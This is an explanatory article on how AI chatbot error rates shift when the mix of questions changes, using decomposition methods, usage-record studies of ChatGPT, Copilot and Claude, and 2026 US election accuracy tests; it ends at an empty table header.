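# Measuring AI error rates when the mix of questions changes and demand surges

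## How an error rate depends on the mix of questions

To measure how often an AI chatbot answers questions wrongly, a tester gives it a set of questions, compares each answer with the ground truth (the verified correct answer) and calculates the percentage that are wrong. This percentage is the error rate, and the person or model that decides whether an answer is wrong is the grader. The error rate depends on the questions as well as the chatbot, just as a car's fuel consumption depends on the roads it travels as well as the car.

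This dependence matters most when the questions change quickly. An event period is a run of days or weeks in which unusually many people ask about one matter, often with a deadline. Elections, tax deadlines, exams, epidemics and breaking news produce such periods. The rest of the time is the ordinary period, when testers measure most error rates. Elections have received the most testing, including the US midterms of 3 November 2026. In a Pew Research Center survey earlier that year, about half of American adults reported using chatbots, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026).

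### The weighted average

Suppose someone sorts all the questions that a chatbot receives in a week into categories, with each question in exactly one. The query mix is the share of all questions that falls in each category during that period. The category error rate is the share of answers within one category that are wrong. The overall error rate is the average of the category error rates, with the query mix as weights:

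E = Σ qₖ × eₖ

Here qₖ is the share of questions in category k, eₖ is that category's error rate, and the shares add up to 1. A category that receives one question in a thousand can add at most a tenth of a percentage point to E, even if every answer in it is wrong. If error rates differ between categories, a change in the shares can change E even when every eₖ stays the same.

The numbers in the following example are invented. They describe one chatbot in an ordinary week and in the week of an election.

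| Category | Share, ordinary week | Error rate | Wrong answers per million questions | Share, election week | Error rate | Wrong answers per million questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 99.5% | 4% | 39,800 | 98.5% | 4% | 39,400 |
| Politics | 0.4% | 10% | 400 | 1.0% | 10% | 1,000 |
| How to vote | 0.1% | 14% | 140 | 0.5% | 20% | 1,000 |
| All questions | 100% | 4.03% | 40,340 | 100% | 4.14% | 41,400 |

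The overall error rate rises from 4.03% to 4.14%, a change few people would notice on a chart, while wrong answers about how to vote rise about sevenfold, from 140 to 1,000 per million questions. The two can also move in opposite directions. If the company had reduced the error rate on general questions from 4% to 3.8% in the same week, the overall rate would have fallen to 3.94%, and the voting answers would have been just as bad.

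In practice, the shares have to come from usage records and the error rates from tests, but the difficulty in the example is general. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025), a paper on prediction models, starts from subgroups for this reason. Its procedure first tests whether performance changed by a large amount in any subgroup, then examines whether a shift in the inputs or in the outcomes explains the change.

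### Splitting the rise

Wrong voting answers rose by 860 per million questions. Of these, 560 would have occurred even if the chatbot had handled voting questions as well as before, because each million included 4,000 more of them and the old error rate was 14%. This is the mix effect, the part of a change that comes from people asking different questions. Another 60 came from the error rate rising six points on the 1,000 voting questions that people would have asked anyway. This is the rate effect, the part that comes from the system doing better or worse within a category. The remaining 240 are the 4,000 additional questions multiplied by the six-point increase. Statisticians call this part the interaction, and it arises only because both changes happened together.

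With a prime for the election week, the same split for the overall error rate reads:

E′ − E = Σ (q′ₖ − qₖ) eₖ + Σ qₖ (e′ₖ − eₖ) + Σ (q′ₖ − qₖ)(e′ₖ − eₖ)

Across the three categories, wrong answers rise by 1,060 per million. The mix effect accounts for 760 of these, with voting adding 560, politics adding 600, and general questions subtracting 400 because they make up a smaller share. The rate effect adds 60 and the interaction adds 240, both entirely from voting. Adding only the mix effect to the ordinary rate gives 4.11%, the overall error rate the chatbot would have had with the election week's mix of questions and the ordinary week's accuracy. Recomputing an overall rate with another period's mix of questions is called reweighting.

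The method comes from demography. In 1955 Evelyn Kitagawa of the University of Chicago published a way to explain why two populations have different death rates. One may have more old people, or a higher death rate at each age. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, recount how Alan Blinder and Ronald Oaxaca each published a regression version in 1973 to study wage gaps, without knowing of her work or each other's. The regression version is more general. With the same reference rates, the two versions give the same result when the outcome is a yes or no, the explanatory variables are categories and the regression is an ordinary linear one. A right-or-wrong grade with one category per question meets those conditions. Kitagawa's version needs only each category's share and rate, not individual records, which Oaxaca and Sierminska note is convenient where privacy is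 a concern. A chatbot company could publish its question shares and error rates without disclosing any conversations.

Analysts can treat the interaction in different ways. Kitagawa offered a three-part version, which keeps it separate, and a two-part version, which values each change at the average of the two periods. In the invented example, the two-part version attributes 680 of the 860 additional wrong voting answers to the mix (4,000 more questions at an average error rate of 17%) and 180 to the rate (a six-point rise on an average of 3,000 questions). Other analysts give the whole interaction to one factor, so the mix accounts for either 560 or 800 of the 860. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) notes that these schemes agree when the interaction is zero and can differ considerably when it is not. In this example the interaction is more than a quarter of the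 rise, so it seems better to report it separately.

The choice of categories matters at least as much, because the rate effect depends on how the analyst draws them. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), a recent application of Kitagawa's method, uses cells that combine occupation, industry and seniority, so a shift from junior to senior posts within one occupation counts as a change of composition. Coarser cells would have put the same shift into the within-cell part. Similarly, the invented voting category could consist of questions about polling hours, with 10% wrong answers, and questions about deadlines, with 30% wrong. If four in five questions concern hours, the category's error rate is 14%. If half of them do, it is 20%. The whole increase would then count as a rate effect, even if the chatbot had not changed and people were only asking harder voting questions.

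If traffic doubles while the mix and the category error rates stay the same, the number of wrong answers doubles but the overall error rate doesn't change. Suppose the invented chatbot answers 100 million questions in the ordinary week and 120 million in the election week. Wrong voting answers then rise from 14,000 to 120,000. At the old volume they would have risen to 100,000, so the changes in mix and accuracy account for 86,000 of the increase, and the higher volume adds the other 20,000. At the ordinary rate of 140 wrong voting answers per million questions, the extra 20 million questions would have added only 2,800. If heavy traffic also slowed the servers and made the answers worse, the resulting errors would be part of the rate effect.

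### Four things that move a measured rate

An error rate measured from few answers will vary by chance alone. How much it varies depends on the effective sample size, which is the number of independent answers that would give the same precision as the sample. A tester who asks a chatbot ten questions a hundred times each has a thousand answers, but far fewer independent ones.

Apart from chance, a measured error rate can change because the questions, the facts of the world, the system or the grading changed. A change in the questions appears in the mix effect, at least if the categories are fine enough to capture it. Changes in the facts, the system and the grading all appear in the rate effect, and the arithmetic cannot separate them.

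On 21 July 2024 President Biden gave up his candidacy for re-election, which gave people reason to ask whether states could still change the names on the ballot. Within hours, a false answer from Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X, was circulating on social media. It listed nine states as having passed their ballot deadlines, but all nine still allowed changes. Five secretaries of state, who oversee elections in their states, complained to Musk in a letter (Minnesota Secretary of State, 2024). A tester who had drawn up a list of election questions that June would be unlikely to have thought of this one, which concerned deadlines for parties and candidates rather than voters.

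In June 2026 the US Supreme Court upheld a Mississippi law under which officials count mail ballots that arrive up to five days after Election Day if they are postmarked by that day. Fourteen states kept their grace periods for regular mail ballots, according to WTOP News' *Supreme Court ruling gives a reprieve to states with grace periods* (2026). Ohio had already changed its law in expectation of the opposite ruling. A chatbot that kept repeating Ohio's old rule would have been right before the change and wrong after it, even though neither the question nor the software had changed. Illinois kept its rule, and its elections board canceled a $300,000 advertising campaign it had planned in case voters needed to learn a new one.

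Companies change their chatbots during event periods, sometimes for only one category of question. The Decoder's *X's Grok now sends users to vote.gov* (2024) reported that, after the secretaries' letter, X began directing people who searched for election terms to the government site vote.gov. Microsoft told NPR in 2026 that it had improved how its chatbot Copilot responds to election questions and was still refining it. A chatbot that searches the web can also give different answers even if its maker changes nothing, because the pages it finds have changed. AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny* (2026) describes three AI tools that repeated an unfounded allegation against a Texas Senate candidate when NewsGuard, a company that tracks disinformation, asked about it. The facts had not changed when AFP later repeated the test, but the allegation had become widely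 known as a fabrication, and the tools cited fact-checkers.

The system a tester reaches may differ from the one the public uses. Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), a nonprofit focused on democracy research, ran part of its 2026 tests through an application programming interface, which lets researchers send questions automatically. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, objected that some of its safeguards may not have been active there. IFPG replied that it had compared this route with the public one in a separate internal study and found similar results. A tester who switched routes between an ordinary week and an election week would have to establish whether the route affects the results before interpreting any difference between the weeks.

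The same answers can yield very different error rates depending on how they are graded. In October 2026, IFPG found a clear factual error in 5.1% of all chatbot answers, and a clear error or a misleading claim in 10.9%. Forum AI found at least one factual error in almost 40% of answers to election questions, but it also used different questions and models, so nobody could tell from the headline figures how much of the gap comes from the graders. Within a single series of tests, if graders become stricter as an election approaches, or their list of correct answers goes out of date, the measured rate can change even if the chatbot behaves as it did before.

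### New questions and new answers

A surge in questions about deadlines and a change in the deadline itself may raise the error rate by the same amount, but they call for different remedies. A change in the right answer is easy to overlook because the wording of the question doesn't reveal it. In many states, the correct answer to "Can I still register to vote?" is yes on the day of the deadline and no the next morning. A chatbot that says yes on both days has an error rate on this question of 0% the first day and 100% the second.

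The correct answer to a question can depend on where the user is as well as on the date. The New York Attorney General's *Attorney General James Warns Voters Against Relying on AI Chatbots* (2024) describes a chatbot that told a user in Kings County to vote early at any site in the county. That is generally the rule in New York State outside New York City, but Kings County is in the city, where voters have assigned sites. Two questions should therefore count as the same only if they use the same words and come from the same place on the same date. If more people in New York City start asking, the mix of questions changes even if everyone uses the same words.

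Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, built a method for separating such causes in prediction models. One of their examples is a model that predicts from census data whether a person has a job. After training on West Virginia it is right 70% of the time there and 61% of the time in Maryland. Maryland may have more people of the kinds that the model already found difficult in West Virginia. People who look alike in the data may be employed at different rates in the two states. Or Maryland may have kinds of people whom the model seldom or never met in training. The method constructs a shared population, made up of the kinds of people common in both states, and goes from one state to the other in three steps:

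1. from West Virginia's population to the shared one, at West Virginia's error rates;
2. from West Virginia's error rates to Maryland's, within the shared population;
3. from the shared population to Maryland's, at Maryland's error rates.

The steps add up to the whole drop, with no interaction left over, because each step starts where the previous one ended. The shared population is needed because nobody can compare two error rates for a kind of person who appears in only one state.

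For a chatbot, the middle step corresponds to a change in the right answers to questions that people ask in both periods. If this change has a large effect, the tester needs new ground truth because the old grades no longer apply. If people are only asking more of the familiar hard questions, the tester can reweight the old results. Questions like the one about ballot changes in July 2024 have no ordinary error rate to reweight, so someone has to collect and grade new answers. However, a stricter grader could be mistaken for a change in the right answers, since Cai and colleagues list changes in measurement error among the things that can alter the relation between inputs and outcomes.

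Credit scoring has the same problem. Banks track how well a score separates borrowers who repay from those who default, and a fall in that measure may make the model look as if it is failing. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) proposes reweighting an older sample of borrowers until it resembles the current ones. If the measure falls by a similar amount in the reweighted sample, the borrowers have become harder to separate and the model itself may be no worse.

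### Consequences and deadlines

An overall error rate counts a wrong film release date and a wrong registration deadline equally. A consequential error is a wrong answer that could cause real loss if someone followed it. In IFPG's October data, according to NPR, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, while 5.9% contained an error that could lead a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Even within this category, more than half of the faulty answers were probably harmless to the person who asked.

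A wrong deadline can harm voters whether it is too late or too early. In one example that NPR saw, Claude gave dates for registering online and by mail in Michigan that were later than the real ones. AFP reported that in Forum AI's study, Google's Gemini gave 3 November as the last day to request a mail ballot in Pennsylvania, a week after the actual deadline. Someone who trusts such a date and waits will miss the real deadline. A date that is too early harms someone who asks after the false date but before the true one and gives up, though it doesn't harm someone who hears it in time and hurries. The New York Attorney General warned of this in 2024, when some chatbots gave wrong registration deadlines that could have persuaded voters it was too late to register.

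Outside event periods, there is usually time to correct a mistake. The user reads something else, an official sends back a form, or the company fixes the answer. After a deadline, these corrections come too late. Grok's false statement about ballot deadlines went uncorrected from 21 July to 31 July 2024. If an AI system started giving a false registration date ten days before the real deadline, an equally slow correction would arrive on the last day.

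People also tend to ask questions when there is least time to correct a wrong answer. Street, Murray and colleagues (2015) counted Google searches about voter registration in the 67 days before the 2012 US presidential election in *Estimating Voter Registration Deadline Effects with Web Search Data*. In most states, searches peaked at the registration deadline and again on Election Day and the Monday before it, when registration had typically been closed for weeks. They used the relationship between searches and registrations before the deadline to estimate that 3 to 4 million more Americans would have registered in time to vote if every state had kept registration open until Election Day. The estimate assumes that a search after the deadline signals as much intention to register as one before it. This assumption is open to doubt, but it doesn't affect the observed peaks.

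A single deadline can affect many people. In 2024, more than 250,000 ballots in Washington State were postmarked on time but arrived after Election Day, according to a statement from the state's secretary of state quoted in Texas Public Radio's *The Supreme Court upholds grace periods for mail-in ballots* (2026). Washington counts such ballots, but in a state without a grace period, a voter who relied on a chatbot's outdated answer and mailed a ballot on the last day would probably learn of the mistake only after the count, if at all.

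The harm from a wrong answer therefore depends on the date and the state as well as the category. Eleven states allowed registration on Election Day in 2012, and in those states Street and colleagues found a single peak in searches, on and shortly before that day. A chatbot that told someone searching then that registration had closed could have kept that person from voting. In a state that had closed its rolls three weeks earlier, a chatbot that said registration was still open would have sent the person on a wasted trip.

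## What usage records show about changing questions

Measuring the query mix in a given week requires sorting the questions people asked by topic. Only the companies that run chatbots have full records of these questions. Typically, a company uses a language model to assign a topic to each conversation in a sample, then publishes each topic's share without any of the text. The published figures cover slow changes over a year or more as well as sudden ones around a vote or a tax deadline.

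### A year of drift in ChatGPT

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, sampled about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations from between May 2024 and June 2025. They picked one message from each and had a model assign it to one of 24 categories, which they grouped into seven topics. They also gave the model up to ten earlier messages, since a message like "10 more" makes no sense alone. The table below shows how five of the topics changed. Its last column is arithmetic based on the study's finding that total messages grew more than fivefold over the year.

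| Topic | Share, July 2024 | Share a year later | Growth in messages if the total grew fivefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 36% | 24% | 3.3 times |
| Practical guidance | 29% | 29% | 5 times |
| Seeking information | 14% | 24% | 8.6 times |
| Technical help | 12% | 5% | 2.1 times |
| Multimedia | 2% | 7% | about 18 times |

Writing's share of messages fell by a third, while the number of writing requests more than tripled. Both figures come from the same time of year, so the seasons are unlikely to explain the shift. The shift matters for error rates because a factual answer can be wrong in ways that a polished email usually can't. If, hypothetically, the error rate were five percentage points higher for factual answers than for writing, moving a tenth of all messages from writing to factual questions would alone raise the overall error rate by half a percentage point.

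The "Seeking information" category gained about 0.8 points a month on average, more than an election or a tax deadline adds to its own topic in any of the records discussed here. An analyst who compared the overall error rate in an election week with the rate a year earlier would therefore measure a good deal of drift along with the effect of the election. The ordinary period used for comparison should be close to the event, but not so close that people have already started asking about it.

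New features also change the mix. Multimedia requests spiked in April 2025, when ChatGPT gained new image-generation abilities, and then settled at a higher level than before. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that they rose to 7.8% of messages after another image release in April 2026. The share had been just over 7% in mid-2025, so the net gain was small. If a company released such a feature during an election campaign, the share of election questions could fall even if people asked as many as before.

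OpenAI has since turned the study into a regular publication. Its *Signals individual data* (2026), updated on 26 October 2026, covers messages up to September 2026 from accounts that individuals manage, but excludes business accounts and the programming tool Codex. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) cites global shares from Signals of 28.1% for writing and 37.3% for work-related messages. Both lie between the 2024 and 2025 values in the original study, where the work-related share fell from 47% to 27%. The paper doesn't give a month for the Signals figures, which could be averages over a long period, so they are weak evidence that the earlier trends have reversed.

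### New users and old habits

The query mix can change because the same people ask different things or because different people arrive. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, tried to separate these two causes using conversations from Microsoft's Bing Copilot between January and September 2024. They excluded everyone who had used it in the first three months, so the remaining users were probably new. From the other six months, they drew about 1,000 conversations a day to represent the population, along with the complete histories of 11,905 users.

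In the daily samples, simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% of conversations in the first ten days to 49.2% in the last ten, while more complex research rose from 12.7% to 19.2%. The individual histories showed much smaller changes, some in the opposite direction. Hicke and Tomlinson then grouped people who had used Copilot on only one to four days by when they had joined. Those who joined later already behaved like the later population, so most of the trend came from new arrivals.

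The ChatGPT data point partly in the other direction. Chatterji and colleagues attribute the fall in work-related messages mainly to changes within groups of users who signed up at the same time. But a group's mix of questions can shift even if each member keeps asking the same kinds of questions, for example if its office workers write less and its students write more.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) have better evidence on this point in *How People Use ChatGPT* because they could follow individuals over time. They paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for their complete ChatGPT histories. Over three years, the share of conversations in which users mainly expressed views or feelings rose from a few percent to roughly a fifth or more in every country. The share also rose within individual users' histories. The participants were crowdworkers, and two thirds were men,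 so the size of the change may not carry over to other people.

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that users had tried twice as many kinds of task six months after signing up as in their first 28 days. This is a running total, so it cannot fall. Hicke and Tomlinson counted separately for each quarter of a user's active days and found that the number of different tasks and subjects fell by roughly 10–30%. Both can be true, since a user can keep trying new kinds of task while doing fewer different things in each period.

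For an event lasting a few weeks, the Copilot result is probably more relevant because it covers months rather than years. It suggests that testers shouldn't assume this year's users ask the same questions as last year's. The user base is still changing. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) describes growth across age groups and in more countries. However, none of these studies looked at an event. A deadline could lead a person with very fixed habits to ask one unusual question and then return to their usual tasks, such as editing emails.

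### Elections in the Claude data

OpenAI's 24 categories include recipes, translation and role play, but not politics. A question about a voter registration deadline would presumably count as a request for specific information, as would one about a football score, so a surge in election questions could go unnoticed in these data.

Anthropic's records of its chatbot Claude are more useful here. The company's analysis tool, Clio, writes short descriptions of conversations and groups them by topic. It draws the topics from the conversations rather than from a preset list, which makes unexpected topics easier to notice but makes months harder to compare, because the boundaries between topics can shift.

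According to Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024), election-related activity made up less than 0.5% of use across all its products that year and just over 1%, at least double that share, in the weeks before the US vote. In about two thirds of the election-related conversations that Clio analyzed, people asked Claude to explain or analyze politics, policies, current events or political data. If that proportion held across all products in the weeks before the vote, other election-related activity, including questions about how to vote, made up only about a third of 1% of use in that period.

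A surge can also include questions that a model cannot answer correctly from memory. France called a snap election in the summer of 2024, but Claude's training data ended in April, so Claude could not give accurate information about the new dates. A count of topics would have recorded questions about those dates as ordinary election questions. Anthropic responded by stating the limit of Claude's knowledge more clearly in its instructions to the model and in a banner for users.

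*Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, published by the newsletter Free Systems in 2026, gives the most careful estimate of an election's effect. It used the Anthropic Economic Index, a public dataset that shows each topic's share of Claude conversations by month and US state. In April and May 2026, politics and public records made up about half a percent of American conversations, ranking 66th of 189 topics. Nearly half of the political conversations ended in an explanation, compared with less than a fifth of the others. Only 3% of the political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. Political conversations are therefore more likely than most to contain factual claims that a grader could check.

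Eleven states held congressional primaries in May. Eight of them had enough political conversations for the index to report a share in both months. In those eight, the average share rose from about 0.4% in April to 0.5% in May, an increase of roughly 25%. But something else might have made Americans everywhere more interested in politics in May, so Free Systems compared these states with 22 others whose primaries came later. The calculation, known as difference-in-differences, is:

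effect = (May share − April share, in the eight states) − (May share − April share, in the 22 states)

The share in the 22 states barely changed. The estimated effect of the primaries is about 0.1 percentage points, or 20%, slightly less than the raw increase. The method assumes that without the primaries, the share would have changed by the same amount in both groups of states.

Eight states are few, and Free Systems ran several checks in case the result was a fluke:

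- It removed the states with June primaries from the comparison, since people there might already have been asking in May. The estimate hardly changed.
- It looked at geopolitics, personal finance, news writing and news aggregation. None showed a similar rise in the eight states.
- It repeated the calculation for all 210 topics with enough data and adjusted for how noisy each one was. Only two topics rose more than politics.

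A topic picked at random would rank in the top three of 210 about 1.4% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation for politics ranking there. But some of the eight states may have had political news unrelated to the voting, which could also explain the rise. A further test would be to repeatedly pick eight of the 30 states at random and see how often they show as large a rise as the eight that voted.

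The estimate is probably too low. In April, Google searches for "primary election" were already well above those in the comparison states in the eight states. If people used Claude in the same way, the April figures included part of the surge, and subtracting them removed that part from the estimate.

Monthly figures also average out any changes in the days around the vote. If the whole 0.1-point increase came from a single week in May, that week's share would have more than doubled, from 0.4% to about 0.84%. A monthly rise of a fifth could therefore include a weekly surge as large as the one Anthropic reported in 2024.

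### Taxes, the November forecast and exams

Over the same two months, the share of Claude conversations about taxes fell from 0.34% in April to 0.14% in May, a drop twice the estimated effect of a primary. The federal filing deadline in mid-April applies across the country, so there is no comparison group, but few other explanations seem plausible for a fall of more than half. The April figure averages the rush before the deadline with the quiet after it. If the share had already fallen to its May level in the second half of April, it would have been about 0.54% in the first half, nearly four times the May level.

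To measure how tax questions affect the error rate, a tester would need figures from before and after the deadline. A single rate for April would weight the answers by a mix of questions that may not have existed on any day of the month.

Free Systems used Oregon to forecast the effect of the November midterms. About 37% of Oregon adults voted in the May primary, the highest turnout among the states that voted that month, and Oregon also had the largest increase in political conversations. Free Systems expected 40–45% of American adults to vote in November. If politics' national share of Claude conversations rose about as much as Oregon's, it would reach about 0.7%, and politics would move up to 41st place.

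Free Systems calls the calculation crude. It depends on one state, whose rise was the largest of the eight and may be partly due to chance. General elections also get far more news coverage than primaries, which could push the figure higher. The natural test is the index's monthly share for October and November, using the same definition of politics. Anthropic's 2024 figure of just over 1% is not a suitable benchmark because it covered other products and counted election-related activity rather than politics as a whole.

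Education could move the mix much further. Tutoring and teaching made up 10.2% of ChatGPT messages in the study by Chatterji and colleagues. A hypothetical one-third fall in such requests during a school holiday would shift the mix by more than three points, over thirty times the estimated effect of a primary. Because the category is so large, a modest seasonal change in studying would outweigh a dramatic change in political questions. A tester comparing July with early November would have to allow for the school calendar as well as the election.

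### What the records leave out

Usage records may omit the people who matter most during an event. Chatterji and colleagues excluded users who said they were under 18, which removes many of those preparing for school exams. They also excluded logged-out users, users who had opted out of sharing messages for training, and deleted conversations. Someone who used ChatGPT without an account to find a polling place would not appear in their data.

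Outsiders can read full conversations in WildChat, a public collection from people who got free access to a chatbot in exchange for sharing their conversations. But its users are unusual. Hicke and Tomlinson found that even occasional WildChat users resembled heavy Copilot users, and 14.5% of the occasional WildChat users' conversations concerned programming, compared with 5.1% for occasional Copilot users. The collection also contains large batches of prompts with identical templates, which look more like the work of software than of people. These batches became so common that Hicke and Tomlinson excluded all data after August 2024 from their main analysis.

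Ma and colleagues also used the later data. In their Australian subset, self-expression stayed below 10% of conversations for most of 2023 and 2024, then reached 60% in June 2025. If real, this change would be larger than any that an election or deadline has produced in the company data. But the way the data was collected changed over the same period, so we may be able to learn little about Australians from the increase.

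Averaging over time can also hide short surges. The ChatGPT study plots topic shares as averages over the previous 28 days. If a topic had five times its usual share for two days, the average would rise by only 29% and stay raised for nearly four weeks after the surge ended. Anthropic labels conversations with the date and hour, so it could measure a daily peak, but the public version of its index gives only monthly figures.

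Small topics are also hard to see, partly because the companies protect users' privacy. OpenAI (2026) publishes figures only for sufficiently large groups of people, and three of the eleven states with May primaries dropped out of the Free Systems analysis because of Anthropic's threshold. For the first release of Signals, OpenAI classified 100,000 messages a month from the whole world. A state that sent 1% of them would contribute about 1,000, and a topic with a share of 0.5% would appear in about five. OpenAI published topic shares by state only as averages for 2025. It also added random noise to the counts to limit what anyone could learn about a single message, and it rounded the shares to a tenth of a percentage point, which is the size of the entire estimated effect of a primary.

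The models that sort the conversations make mistakes, which distort the results most when a topic is rare. Hicke and Tomlinson based their instructions on earlier work that compared a model's labels with people's. Agreement was 0.57 for what the user wanted and 0.70 for the subject, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. Suppose a model recognizes 90% of political conversations and wrongly labels 0.2% of all others as political. If the true share of politics doubles from 0.5% to 1%, the measured share rises by only 69%, from 0.65% to 1.10%, because it includes a nearly constant share of false labels.

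Anthropic's index counts conversations and Signals counts messages, but an error rate is the share of answers that are wrong. In the Australian data, tutoring conversations averaged 3.13 turns and translation conversations averaged 1.35, so the same number of conversations would contain more than twice as many answers for tutoring as for translation. Anyone who weights an error rate by shares of conversations has to correct for this difference, or grade one answer per conversation and say so.

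None of these records show whether the answers were right. Chatterji and colleagues had a model rate the quality of exchanges, partly from what the user wrote next, but that measures satisfaction. A person who doesn't yet know that a registration deadline is wrong has no reason to complain about it. Hicke and Tomlinson had a model judge whether Copilot completed the user's task. Two people who made the same judgment on a sample agreed only 62% of the time, and Hicke and Tomlinson concluded that the label mostly reflected how concrete the task was. A clear answer giving last year's deadline would probably count as a completed task.

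## One-off tests of chatbots on election questions

In a one-off test, a tester collects a chatbot's answers to a list of questions over a few days or weeks and reports the share that were wrong. At least five organizations tested chatbots this way on elections held in 2026. Their headline figures range from 5% to 90%, largely because of differences in test design rather than differences between the chatbots.

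### Building a test

The best-documented of these tests comes from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a London-based research organization. Its researchers collected 2,400 answers in mid-June from the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek and Meta AI (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, 2026).

For each of ten states, the researchers wrote 15 ordinary questions, such as "Can I vote by mail in Ohio?", and five leading ones, such as "Why is Michigan against cleaning its voter rolls?" Seven of the ordinary questions covered the same topics in every state, including registration, identification and mail ballots. The other eight were about that state's own rules or recent changes to them. Current and former election officials advised on what voters ask. The researchers asked six chatbots all 200 questions in both English and Spanish, for a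 total of 2,400 prompts.

Before grading any replies, the researchers wrote a full reference answer to each ordinary question, using official election sites and checking the answer against news of lawsuits and new laws. Each reference answer listed everything a voter would need, including deadlines, exceptions and possible upcoming changes. A correct reply can leave out more items when this list is longer.

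A program then sent the questions to five of the six chatbots through their developer interfaces, with web search on and the location set to the relevant state. Meta offers no comparable interface, so analysts typed the questions into Meta AI by hand and reset its memory after each one. Every chatbot answered every question once.

For the ordinary questions, a language model first compared each answer with the ground truth and pointed out possible faults. Seven analysts then read the answers and gave each a code:

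- accurate, specific and clear;
- incomplete or ambiguous, meaning that the core was right but an omission could lead to a rejected ballot or a missed deadline;
- outdated, such as last cycle's dates or a law that has since changed;
- inaccurate in some other way, such as an invented requirement.

Refusals had their own code. For the leading questions, a language model did all the coding, and analysts checked 5% of its decisions.

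### What the ISD test found

Of the 900 answers to ordinary questions in English, 71% were accurate and complete. Another 16% were incomplete, 6% were outdated and 6% were inaccurate, which makes 29% with some fault after rounding. ISD counts only the outdated and inaccurate answers, 12% of the total, as misleading enough to affect people's ability to vote. But its definition of an incomplete answer covers omissions that lead to a rejected ballot, which are as harmful as false statements. The analysts also put milder omissions in that category, so the share of consequential errors is probably between 12% and 29%.

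Some of the worst results came on questions about recent changes in the law. In 2025 a court ruled that Pennsylvania officials cannot reject a mail ballot only because the voter left the date off the envelope or got it wrong. All six chatbots said in at least one of the two languages that officials could reject such a ballot. Arizona gives voters five calendar days after Election Day to fix a signature that doesn't match, but every chatbot except Gemini gave the older limit of five business days. For an election on Tuesday 3 November, that would put the deadline on Tuesday the 10th instead of Sunday the 8th. These two questions and one each from Ohio and Minnesota made up less than 3% of the list but produced about a tenth of the outdated or inaccurate answers.

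The chatbots also did better when a question named the exact rule. Utah asks people who vote by mail to add four digits of an ID number, but officials can still accept a ballot without them by checking the signature. When ISD asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. Of the 36 answers to three broader questions about voting by mail, nine mentioned the digits, and only four of those nine explained the signature check. Someone who has never heard of the rule can only ask the broader question, so testing with precise questions could make a chatbot look more reliable than it is for ordinary users.

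In Spanish, 55% of answers were accurate and complete, 16 percentage points lower than in English. Incomplete answers accounted for nearly two thirds of the difference, and the share of outdated and inaccurate answers was 18%, compared with 12% in English. One of the largest gaps was on the simplest question, "Can I vote by mail?", which chatbots answered fully 77% of the time in English and 42% in Spanish.

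The chatbots did much better on the leading questions. They rejected the false or misleading premise in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones, and endorsed it in 1% and 2%. The endorsement rates are less certain than they look. Analysts checked a sample of about 30 answers and put the accuracy of the model's coding at between 92% and 100%. Miscoding even a few answers in a hundred could easily produce or hide an endorsement rate of 1%.

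### The other tests

The AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between the news outlet Proof News and a lab at the Institute for Advanced Study, ran an early test of this kind in January 2024. Angwin, Nelson and Palta (2024) report in *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* that more than 40 election officials and AI experts, working in teams, put 26 questions to five models and voted on each of the 130 answers. When they asked how to register to vote in Nevada, all five answers were wrong. Four left out that the state lets people register on the day they vote, and claimed that registration would close weeks earlier.

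GPT-4 did best, with five of its 26 answers inaccurate (about one in five), while three of the other models were inaccurate more than 60% of the time. GPT-4's result is compatible with a true error rate between about 9% and 38%. Angwin and her colleagues said that their sample was small and not representative.

Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates AI models, published two studies in 2026. For the first, in May, it asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about many kinds of news, according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact-check*, a newsletter article by one of Forum AI's experts, reports more than 12,500 answers, which is consistent with each chatbot answering each question once. The second study, released just before the midterms, covered eight models. AFP reported that the models did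 worse on voting logistics than on candidates, and that they attributed false statements to candidates, officials and observers hundreds of times. AFP gave neither the number of questions nor the scoring method, as Infobae's *Casi el 40% de las respuestas de chatbots sobre las elecciones* (2026) pointed out. Nearly 36% of election answers had a factual error in the first study and almost 40% in the second, but the second covered twice as many models, so the difference doesn't show that chatbots got worse.

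IFPG, the nonprofit cited earlier, ran the largest test. By late October it had analyzed 151,872 answers from seven services about 63 closely fought races, according to *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026). The questions covered how to vote, who was winning, what candidates stood for and what their opponents accused them of.

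The Brennan Center for Justice, a nonpartisan policy institute, focused mainly on conspiracy theories in a brief published in early August (Hendrix, 2026, *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*). The chatbots refused to endorse claims such as that voting machines were rigged, even when the researchers kept pressing them. But *Voters Turn to AI Ahead of 2026 Elections* (Mundo Now, 2026) reports that 32.5% of the answers contained at least one factual error and 34.7% had some problem with citations.

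The British think tank Demos asked chatbots about three constituencies in the 2026 Scottish election. Anchor Change reports that the chatbots gave misinformation in response to 34% of the questions. They invented scandals, gave wrong election dates and wrongly said that voters needed identification at the polling station. Scottish voters do need identification for UK Parliament elections, so the chatbots may have applied that rule to the Scottish election by mistake.

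| Test | Chatbots | Subject | Narrower count | Broader count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
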